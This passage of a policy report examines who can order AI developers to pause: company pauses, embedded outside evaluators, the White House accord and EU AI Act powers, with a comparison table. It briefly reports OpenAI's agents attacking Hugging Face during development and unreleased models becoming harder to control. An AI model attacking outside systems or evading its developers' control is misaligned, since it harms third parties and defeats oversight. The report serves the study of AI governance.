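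These episodes show that a developer will sometimes stop without being ordered to. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what repairs were sufficient and when to restart. Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it had a strong reason to keep any pause short.

According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic said it had delayed one stage of training to strengthen security, but neither company announced a general halt.

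### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can judge a pause only if they know what the developer knows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face happen during development. Apollo does such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates of the incidents support it.

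Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its findings. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that the team had only six people, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

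OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

AI developers choose their evaluators, as polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old rules. They have also tried to control what evaluators publish. According to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only removed confidential information, and that evaluators could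 disclose whether it had made major cuts.

Employees who talk to evaluators can provide a useful check on the official account, as confidential comments do in a Texas sunset review. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

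A government could apply the Gujarat reforms to AI by assigning evaluators to developers itself and paying them from a common fund. Random assignment would be harder than it was for factories, because few organizations can evaluate AI systems. Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings, and neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a training run.

### Who can order a developer to stop

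On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to enforce repairs. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and would aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

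Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by restricting a model's sale in the EU or having it withdrawn or recalled.

| | Who decides whether to stop | Whose evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Mainly its own | Development continues |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Mainly its own | Development of a Critical model halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
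| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The evaluators', using access the developer grants | Development continues |
| White House accord | The developer, overseen by its board committee | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | Development continues |
| EU's AI Act | European Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluations | The model stays on sale |

Only OpenAI's framework makes stopping the default, and OpenAI can end the halt itself. Of the deciders in the table, only the Commission has authority that doesn't depend on the developer. It can close the European market without American agreement, just as some countries grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. The size of that market gives it some influence over what developers do elsewhere. But restricting sales in Europe alone would not stop a company in California from training a model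 or using it internally, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with no customer involved.

Existing law may give American agencies some power. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts. If it treated broken safety promises as deception, voluntary promises would become easier to believe, though companies might make vaguer ones. A White House task force is also considering whether to require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under such a rule, the government would get evidence earlier but would still need the authority to act on it.
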